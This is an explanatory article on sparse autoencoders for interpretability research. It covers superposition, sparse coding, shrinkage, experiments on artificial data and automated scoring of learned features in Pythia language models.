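# Sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in neural networks, and the methods their limits led to

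## Why single neurons were hard to interpret

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or an apostrophe, so that a person can tell what the larger network is representing at a given moment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. Researchers took it up for language models in 2022 and 2023, after they had run into trouble with the simpler approach of interpreting one neuron at a time.

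### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. It is a vector, so you can also picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A neuron is one hidden unit of the network, and its value is one coordinate of its layer's activation. The network computes this value by taking a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adding a constant (the bias) and applying a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

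Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It projects the residual stream into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function there, projects the result back down and adds it to the stream. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) presents this division of labour between the two kinds of layer only as a generalisation, since what each one does remains an open question.

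The neurons of a language model are the coordinates of that larger space inside the MLP layer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its own value times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Understanding a neuron therefore requires knowing which inputs make it fire and what it adds to the residual stream when it does.

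Reverse-engineering a neural network requires breaking it into parts, because the whole is far too big to inspect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, about as small as such models get. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have more than 10<sup>154</sup> possible states, far too many to search. But if each neuron had a meaning that held regardless of what the others were doing, 512 descriptions would cover the whole layer.

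### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

Some neurons can be interpreted on their own. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that some neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, respond to curves at one particular angle. After thousands of hours studying the network, the researchers understood these neurons well enough to set the weights of replacements by hand and get much the same behaviour.

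The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was detecting a shared property, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one.

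Single neurons looked even harder to interpret in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a 512-neuron layer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such mixed responses were not unusual. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports a 2020 count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

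Neurons with several meanings are even harder to interpret when researchers try to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### The superposition hypothesis

Perhaps, then, the neuron is the wrong unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. The term is hard to define firmly. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Word vectors provide an older example of how a direction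 can represent a property. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

In this picture, an activation is a weighted sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which $W_i$ lies along one of the axes. There is no reason to expect this in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the model's output. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Polysemantic neurons in an MLP layer therefore need an explanation.

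Elhage and colleagues propose superposition as the explanation, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Their smallest case has two features and one dimension. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second −1, so the network stores the single number $x_1 - x_2$. Applying a ReLU to that number recovers the first feature, and flipping its sign before applying the ReLU recovers the second. The readout is perfect if only one feature is present, but if both are present at full strength, they cancel and both are lost. The scheme is useful when the features are sparse, because features that are rarely present are hardly ever present together.

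Their general model works the same way. It compresses a list of $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error, weighted by feature importance. With five features and two dimensions, if every feature is always present, the model represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. In the two-feature case, as sparsity and importance vary, the best solution switches abruptly between dropping a feature, overlapping it with the other and giving it its own dimension.

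The pentagon also shows the problem of interference, where one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Take five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far arrows read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the active feature's reading. A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings, but it also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in general terms, saying that a nonlinear readout suppresses small interference but also shrinks the true values.

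A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with $d$. In 768 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.036 (the cosine of the angle between them), which means they are about 88 degrees apart. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their interference partly cancels and comes to about 0.16, which a bias can mostly filter out. If several hundred are active, the noise is about as large as the signal. Storing more features than dimensions therefore depends mainly on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones share.

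The cancelling is typical but not guaranteed. For a single linear readout to work on every possible combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly as the square of the number of features active at once, according to a result by Garg and colleagues reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

An MLP layer has to compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature, and most features had no neuron. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and when each feature was present only one time in a thousand, all of them were. At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that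 activate such a neuron most strongly would conclude that it represented only one feature. Researchers had already found language-model neurons like this, which seem to have one meaning when they fire strongly and several when they fire weakly.

These results come from networks with a few dozen hidden dimensions, trained on synthetic data that the experimenters deliberately made sparse. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition in real networks is a hypothesis, which Cammarata disputed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026.

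A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that can only be on or off. Four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A occurs, but must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three options, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always splits its prediction between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. This means that preventing superposition does not guarantee neurons that each represent one feature. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train models without superposition, going as far as letting only one neuron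 fire at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. That left the option of taking an ordinary trained model and looking for its feature directions afterwards.

### From principal components to sparse coding

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for finding directions in data. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It can't return more directions than the space has dimensions, so if a layer of 512 neurons holds several thousand features, PCA must miss most of them.

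PCA returns too few directions, and those it returns need not be features. In the pentagon, if the five features are equally common, independent and equally strong, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of axes. Most activations lie along one of five arrows, which reveals the features, but a method that uses only variance can't detect this pattern.

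Sparse coding describes each data point as a sum of directions from an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the space has dimensions, and requires most coefficients to be zero. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed the idea in the 1990s to explain vision. They took small patches of natural photographs and searched for a set of patterns such that adding a few of them together would reproduce any patch. They found short edges, each at its own position and angle, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex. PCA on such patches gives ripples that cover the whole patch and resemble nothing in the cortex. Elhage and colleagues cite this line of work as a reason to expect sparse features.

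With an overcomplete dictionary, many different sums give the same vector, and the demand for sparsity is what picks one out. In the pentagon, the first arrow equals 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours. That description has coefficients adding up to 3.24, while using the arrow itself costs 1. Sparse coding usually works with just this cost, the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which goes by the name of the L1 penalty. For an activation $x$ and a dictionary $\Phi$, it looks for the coefficients $\alpha$ that minimise

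$$\|x - \Phi\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. To learn the dictionary, the algorithm alternates between finding the best coefficients for the current directions and adjusting the directions slightly to reduce the error.

Several groups had applied dictionary learning to fixed word vectors, where each word has one vector whatever its context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues applied it inside BERT, a transformer language model with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They learned one dictionary for all the layers together. They had first examined the 768 coordinates one by one and found no meaning in them, as one would expect, since nothing distinguishes those axes from other directions in the space.

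One learned direction responded to the word "left". In the earliest layer it responded to every sense of the word, but by the fourth it was strongly active only when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the house". On a corpus that linguists had labelled by hand, the direction's activation alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model that the team had trained specifically to label parts of speech. By layer 10, another direction responded mainly to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In that layer, 95.5% of its top 200 examples fitted the pattern, compared with none in layer 6.

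Yun and colleagues also wrote test sentences for a direction that seemed to respond to strings of adjectives. Its coefficient was 9.5 on the original sentence, 9.2 with other adjectives of praise, 6.2 with neutral ones and zero on an unrelated sentence with a quotation mark. These results are decent evidence of what activates the direction, but not of whether BERT uses it. Testing that requires an intervention such as ablation, which means setting a component to zero and seeing how the network's output changes.

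The other drawback was the amount of computation. The procedure runs a new search of up to 1,000 steps to find the coefficients for each word vector, and learning the dictionary took about two days on one graphics card. Bricken and colleagues, who wanted to train on 8 billion activations, tried several classic methods of this kind and gave them up, partly because of the scale. They also worried that a long search might recover features that the network itself could not, since it has only its next layer to extract them. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through one layer of weights and a ReLU, which is roughly what an MLP layer has.

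## How a sparse autoencoder works, and its first test on artificial data

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. It usually passes the input through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress the input. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer is wider than the input, and a penalty during training keeps most of that layer's values at zero for any one input.

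### Encoder, decoder and loss

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained one of the simplest versions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$. Its second half, the decoder, turns the coefficients into a copy of the activation, $\hat{x}$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^T c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

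Each row of the matrix $M$ is one learned feature $f_i$, a direction in activation space. Multiplying $M$ by $x$ measures how far the activation points along each direction. The bias $b$ shifts each value up or down, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The results are the coefficients. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds them up.

Using the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder is called tying the weights. Cunningham and colleagues did this because they expected the directions that detect and represent a feature to be nearly the same, and because it halves the memory. Tying the weights did no harm on residual stream activations but some harm on MLP activations. Many other teams train two separate matrices.

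Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

over millions of activations, while the larger network stays frozen. This is the sparse coding objective again, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$.

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, is not enough on its own, because a dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal nothing that the neurons did not. For example, a dictionary twice as wide as the activation has room for every neuron's axis and the opposite of every axis. The code can then copy any activation exactly by listing its positive entries and, separately, the sizes of its negative ones.

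The second term, the L1 penalty, is large for that solution because it uses so many coefficients at once. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients, called L0, would express the aim more directly, but this number stays the same when a nonzero coefficient changes slightly, so gradient descent can't use it. The L1 penalty has a constant slope, so it pushes a coefficient of 0.01 toward zero as hard as a coefficient of 10, and weak coefficients go all the way to zero. With a squared penalty $\alpha c^2$ on a coefficient $c$, the best coefficient for a feature of strength $a$ would be $a/(1+\alpha)$, which can be small but is never zero.

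Training also has to hold every dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise, an autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights could lower its L1 penalty without making the coefficients any sparser. For example, doubling every decoder direction and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero.

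The experimenter chooses $\alpha$ and the size of the dictionary. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active learned features per input and a less accurate copy of the activation. The dictionary size is usually a multiple of the activation's width. For an activation of 512 numbers, a ratio of 4 gives 2,048 learned features and a matrix of about a million weights. If the dictionary has fewer entries than the network has features, it has to leave some out or blend several into one direction. If it has more, the extra entries may duplicate others or stop activating.

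A learned feature is dead when its coefficient is zero on every input. This happens if training pushes its bias so low, or turns its direction so far from the data, that the value before the ReLU is always negative. The ReLU is flat for negative values, so a small change in the feature's weights doesn't affect the autoencoder's output. Gradient descent therefore leaves those weights unchanged, and the feature normally stays dead.

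### An example with three directions

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. Suppose an autoencoder with tied weights and zero bias has found exactly these three directions.

| Activation | Readings before the ReLU | Code $c$ | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1$ | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | $2d_1$ |
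| $d_1 + d_2$ | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | $\frac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)$ |
| $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes the interference and the copy is exact. With two active, the right features are nonzero in the code, but each lowers the other's value by half, so the copy has the right direction but half the right length. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. No method could recover the features from this activation, because it is also zero when no feature is active.

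The error in the middle row arises because the encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass instead of searching for them. Classical sparse coding with a small penalty would find coefficients close to (1, 1, 0), because no combination with a smaller penalty gives that vector. No choice of weights lets an encoder of this form handle each feature alone and every pair correctly. The first coefficient would have to be 1 for $d_1$, for $d_1 + d_2$ and for $d_1 + d_3$, so adding $d_2$ or $d_3$ would have to leave its reading unchanged. Since $d_2$ and $d_3$ together span the plane, the reading then couldn't depend on the activation at all, and the coefficient would also be 1 when only $d_2$ is present, where it should be 0.

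Three features in two dimensions is an extreme case. Features overlap much less in a real network's activations, so the errors are smaller. But the errors still grow with the number of active features, so the method depends on few features being active in the network at once, as well as on sparse coefficients in the autoencoder.

### Why the coefficients come out too small

Training would not actually leave the copy of $2d_1$ exact, because the penalty charges for every unit of the coefficient. Suppose a single feature is active with strength $a$ and the autoencoder has the right direction. The loss for a coefficient $c$ is

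$$(a - c)^2 + \alpha c$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(a - c) + \alpha$, to zero gives $c = a - \alpha/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the best coefficient is 1.5. The correct value of 2 has no error but a penalty of 2, for a total loss of 2. A coefficient of 1.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 1.75. With tied weights, the autoencoder can reach this coefficient by learning a bias of −0.5.

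This effect, called shrinkage or feature suppression, subtracts the same amount from every coefficient. With $\alpha = 1$, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% and a feature of strength 2 loses 25%. A feature of strength 0.4 disappears, because its best coefficient would be negative. Statisticians have long known the same effect in the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression with an L1 penalty.

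In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) looked for the effect in Pythia-70M, a small open language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They divided the squared error by the number of dimensions, which makes the penalty relatively stronger. With their settings, the formula predicts that each coefficient will be about 0.51 too small. The copies were too short, with an average length between 84% and 89% of the original's in five of the six layers.

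The simple derivation explains only part of what Wright and Sharkey saw. They retrained the decoder without the penalty, adding a scaling factor for each learned feature. Weak features grew most in proportion to their size, as the formula implies. But frequently active features also grew more than rare ones, and the formula doesn't include frequency. The retraining reduced the squared error by 9% and undid about a quarter of the damage that the copies did to the language model's predictions. Later designs, such as the one in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), reduce shrinkage by changing how the encoder switches features on.

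Shrinkage mostly affects the coefficients, so an autoencoder can have the right directions even when all its coefficients are too small. The directions are harder to check, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with.

### The 2022 experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge got around this in December 2022 by making up the activations, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and used these as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of a few features, 5 on average, each scaled by a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some features occurred far more often than others.

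The Conjecture team also wanted the artificial features to be correlated, as real ones surely are. But a reader pointed out, and the team agreed, that the procedure correlated only the features' *probabilities*. Two features might both be common, but knowing that one was present gave no information about whether the other was. This makes the data easier than it first appears, and correlation later turned out to be one of the method's main difficulties.

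They then trained autoencoders on the sums alone and compared the learned directions with the true ones. The order of a dictionary is arbitrary, so the comparison has to begin by pairing them up. For each true feature $F_g$, the team found the learned feature $D_j$ with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They averaged these maxima over all $G$ true features and called the result the mean max cosine similarity:

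$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(D_j, F_g)$$

A score of 1 means that every true feature is in the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically score about 0.19, because some direction will be that similar to any given feature by chance. The score counts only the best match for each feature, so duplicates and meaningless extra directions do not lower it.

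Autoencoders with 512 learned features recovered the true features when the L1 penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Smaller penalties left too many learned features active, and larger ones too few. The team's loss divided the squared error by the number of dimensions and the L1 term by the number of learned features, so these penalties correspond to an $\alpha$ between 0.015 and 0.15 in the loss given earlier. By the shrinkage formula, each coefficient then loses at most 0.075, on a scale that runs up to 1.

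Recovery was nearly complete when the dictionary had one to eight times the true number of features, and declined only slowly beyond that. So an experimenter who doesn't know the true number can overestimate it, within reason.

The result surprised the team a little, because they had thought it plausible that an autoencoder would reconstruct the data well but learn the wrong directions. For example, the 256 neuron axes and their opposites would have exactly filled the 512 dictionary entries. But that dictionary needs about 256 active coefficients, with an L1 norm of about 16, while the true description needs 5, with an average L1 norm of 2.5. Training with a suitable L1 penalty found the true description. When the penalty was too small, the autoencoders still reconstructed the data well but did not recover the features, so a low reconstruction error does not by itself indicate success.

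### Harder artificial data

Readers of the post objected that two features per dimension is a mild case of superposition. Later experimenters made the data harder in several ways and got much less encouraging results.

Sparsity is one condition for full recovery of the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis and experiments on artificial data that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the features fully unless those features are extremely sparse. In the 2022 data, about 1% of the features were active at a time.

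Correlation between features is a more serious problem, because it can give the wrong dictionary a lower loss than the right one. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular features of strength 1, and "dog" never occurs without "animal". Describing a dog with the two true features gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single learned feature pointing halfway between the two directions can produce the same vector with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A dictionary with one entry for "animal" and one for the blend therefore has a lower loss than a dictionary with the two true features, and more training will not correct this.

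Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active features does not remove the problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes autoencoders of this kind trained on correlated features, an average of 11 of which were active at once. When the fixed number was too low, the autoencoders mixed correlated features together. An experimenter would need to know the right number in advance, and nobody knows it for a language model.

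*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most elaborate successor to the 2022 data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension, with an average of 34 active at a time. Most of the features are arranged in hierarchies, so a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4,096 learned features because, they argue, real dictionaries are always smaller than the number of features in a large language model. None of the five types of autoencoder they tested, including the standard one with an L1 penalty, recovered the features perfectly. The type that learned the most accurate feature directions reconstructed the data poorly.

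One of the five replaces the single-pass encoder with a method closer to the classical search. It picks the learned feature that best fits the activation, subtracts it, and picks the next from what remains. This method reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well, because it used accidental overlaps between the true directions to improve its reconstructions. The worse recovery is unexpected given the three-direction example, which suggests that this kind of search should help. Bricken and colleagues had feared a different failure from long searches, but this result is another reason to keep the encoder simple.

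Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum requirement. The artificial activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real language model. But a design that passes might still fail on real activations if those have some other structure.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, also studied nested features and found a worse result. None of the 200 trained autoencoders recovered the full dictionary. They did not merge the nested features either, although the loss should favor merging. They reproduced the data almost perfectly but used about ten times too many active coefficients, and the best match for a typical true feature was only 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that Plascencia required. The runs cover 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings,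 so other settings may do better, but they show that training does not necessarily reach the solution with the lowest loss.

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, allow each learned feature to match only one true feature, which is stricter than the 2022 score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the sparsity that gives the most accurate directions differs from the sparsity at which learned features switch on for the right inputs. There may therefore be no single best setting, even when all the true features are known.

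### Choosing settings without knowing the answer

Nobody can compute the recovery score on real activations, because the true features are unknown, so the 2022 team needed another way to choose the penalty and the dictionary size. They found three signs that accompanied good recovery on the artificial data and could be observed without knowing the true features.

The first sign was the appearance of dead learned features. On the artificial data, these were rare when the dictionary was no larger than the true number of features, and they appeared when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The largest dictionary with no dead features had exactly the true size, and the largest penalty that kept it free of them was 0.177, well inside the good range. One could therefore choose the dictionary size by enlarging the dictionary until dead features appear.

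The team called the second sign "loss stickiness". As they raised the penalty, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 term had a similar flat stretch before it fell to zero. Recovery was good where the two flat stretches coincided.

For the third, the team compared dictionaries with each other. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree, while two wrong ones will usually differ because there are many ways to be wrong. The team trained dictionaries of many sizes and computed the mean max cosine similarity between each one and all the larger ones. A dictionary of the right size should score highest. One that is too small should score badly because it contains blends of features, and one that is too large should score somewhat below the highest because its dead entries match nothing.

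Agreement between autoencoders is limited evidence that their features are correct, because two autoencoders with the same loss can make the same mistake. For example, the loss always favors blending "animal" and "dog". A small dictionary can also agree with larger ones by learning only the most common features correctly. One reader thought this had happened in the team's chart, where agreement seemed to peak at half the true dictionary size.

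The team then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model they had built, with 31 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 neurons per MLP layer. This time, the signs of the right dictionary size were inconsistent. No learned features died, even in the largest dictionary (102,400 entries). The losses dropped sharply at about 1,000 entries and were flat around 32,000, but had no clear peak like the one in the artificial data. The similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so dictionaries of different sizes contained largely different directions.

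Taken at face value, the lack of dead entries meant that the model had more than 100,000 features, or 400 for every dimension of its residual stream. The team called this very weak and tentative evidence, and listed other explanations. The autoencoders might not have trained for long enough, the activations might contain noise, or a feature might correspond to a spread of directions instead of a single one. The team also noted that if the number was right, extracting the features of the largest models could take more compute than training those models.

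Many readers remembered the number without its qualifications. In a later comment on the post, Sharkey regretted giving a specific figure and thought that leaving out either the figure or the language-model results would have avoided the misunderstanding.

### The update and the replication

In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made their artificial data and the language model's activations more comparable. They put 512 artificial features into 64 dimensions, and shrank the language model to 16 residual stream dimensions and 64 neurons per MLP layer. The charts for artificial and real activations then looked much more alike. They suspected that the earlier mismatch arose mainly because they had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

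They very tentatively estimated that one MLP layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and that about 600 were easy to label. One learned feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters and another to commas after numbers. But the random sample of 31 they published is less clear than the estimate suggests. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so and one as perhaps broken. Several others responded to two things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". They also chose the labels by looking at the text that activated each learned feature most strongly, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues had already shown how that can make a unit that responds to several features look as if it responds to only one.

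Logan Riggs and a colleague repeated the work on artificial data in June 2023 and the work on language models two weeks later. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) describes a model with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP layer. The replication confirmed the core results and resolved two puzzles.

The original team had found that larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients, which made it awkward to search for good settings. This happened because they divided the L1 term by the dictionary size, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary halved the effective penalty, so they had to double the coefficient to compensate. Without the division, the same coefficient worked over a wide range of dictionary sizes.

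The other puzzle was the low agreement between dictionaries. Riggs and the colleague looked at the individual similarities instead of their average and found two separate groups. Some learned features had nearly identical counterparts in larger dictionaries. For the rest, the best match had a similarity of only about 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give in 128 dimensions. An average can hide this split, because if 15% of the learned features match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.3, the mean is about 0.4.

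Most learned features belonged to the matching group in a dictionary of 512, but not in one of 2,048. The larger dictionary still had more matching features, and many of its unmatched ones were never active. The autoencoders were therefore finding a stable set of directions that outnumbered the 128 neurons. Longer training raised the agreement between dictionaries, but so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever settle on one complete set.

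Each stable direction was spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons by a standard measure of concentration, slightly more than a random direction. This went against one idea from the work on superposition, that a network would give each feature only a few neurons so that the nonlinear function could filter out interference.

Many of the stable directions looked interpretable, including one for letters that stand for variables in equations. But the same model's neurons might have looked just as interpretable to someone browsing the examples that activated them most strongly. A proper comparison would require scoring hundreds of learned features against neurons and principal components, using a language model to write and test the descriptions at about 20 cents a query. The post ended with a request to readers for a few thousand dollars to fund this work.

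## Features found in the Pythia language models, 2023

A grant of model credits from OpenAI funded the scoring that Riggs and a colleague had asked readers to pay for. Cunningham and four colleagues, including Riggs and Sharkey, published the results in September 2023.

They worked mainly on the residual streams of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and Pythia-410M has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The team ran each model on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and saved the activations from one layer at a time. They then trained an autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of these activations, going through them one to three times. A run took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card, whereas Yun and colleagues had needed about two days for one dictionary. The team could therefore train many autoencoders,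 with between half and eight times as many learned features as the residual stream had dimensions.

### Scoring the descriptions automatically

Labeling a dictionary with a thousand entries by hand is tedious, so Cunningham and colleagues used an automated score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had introduced this score for single neurons four months earlier, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model describes what activates a neuron, another predicts the neuron's activity from that description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

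For each learned feature, Cunningham and colleagues took 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded how active the feature was on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity, and it wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activity on each of the 640 tokens in ten new fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random from those in which the activity varied.

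An earlier post from the project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, illustrates the prediction step with the words "the lawyer went to the court". Given the description "legal terminology", the model might predict 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for the rest. If the feature is active only on "lawyer", the correlation between the predicted and actual values is 0.73. If it is active only on "went", the correlation is −0.31. Scale doesn't affect the correlation, so actual values of 5 for "lawyer" and 4 for "court" would give a perfect score of 1.

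The paper lists the first five learned features from the residual stream at layer 1 (counting from zero). Their order in the dictionary is arbitrary, so nobody picked them for being good examples.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
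| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31, and predictions from the second description were slightly worse than chance. The highest-scoring description covers two unrelated things, the number 5 and personal names. A high score therefore shows only that GPT-4 managed to describe when a learned feature is active, not that the feature is monosemantic.

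A low score can also come from a poor description of a sensible feature. In an example from the earlier post, GPT-4 described a learned feature as responding to the dollar sign, and this description scored 0.38. The feature was also active on the pound and euro signs, so "currency symbols" would probably have scored better.

High scores have a different problem, which is that the descriptions can still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test sentences that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the test inputs that activated them fitted the descriptions. Within this group, higher-scoring descriptions were no more accurate.

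Huang and colleagues explain that five random fragments seldom include the cases where a description fails. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but it will nearly always get a perfect score because "2001" almost never turns up in the sample. Huang and colleagues studied neurons, but Cunningham and colleagues scored their learned features on the same kind of small sample. The scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging any single description.

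### Comparison with other kinds of direction

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 learned features in each layer of Pythia-70M, from dictionaries with twice as many entries as dimensions. They did the same for the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal components and the directions from independent component analysis (ICA).

ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve. This makes sense if features are sparse. A direction that mixes many features adds up many small, independent contributions, which produces roughly a bell curve. A direction that lines up with one sparse feature gives values near zero most of the time and a large value occasionally. But ICA, like PCA, can't return more directions than the space has dimensions.

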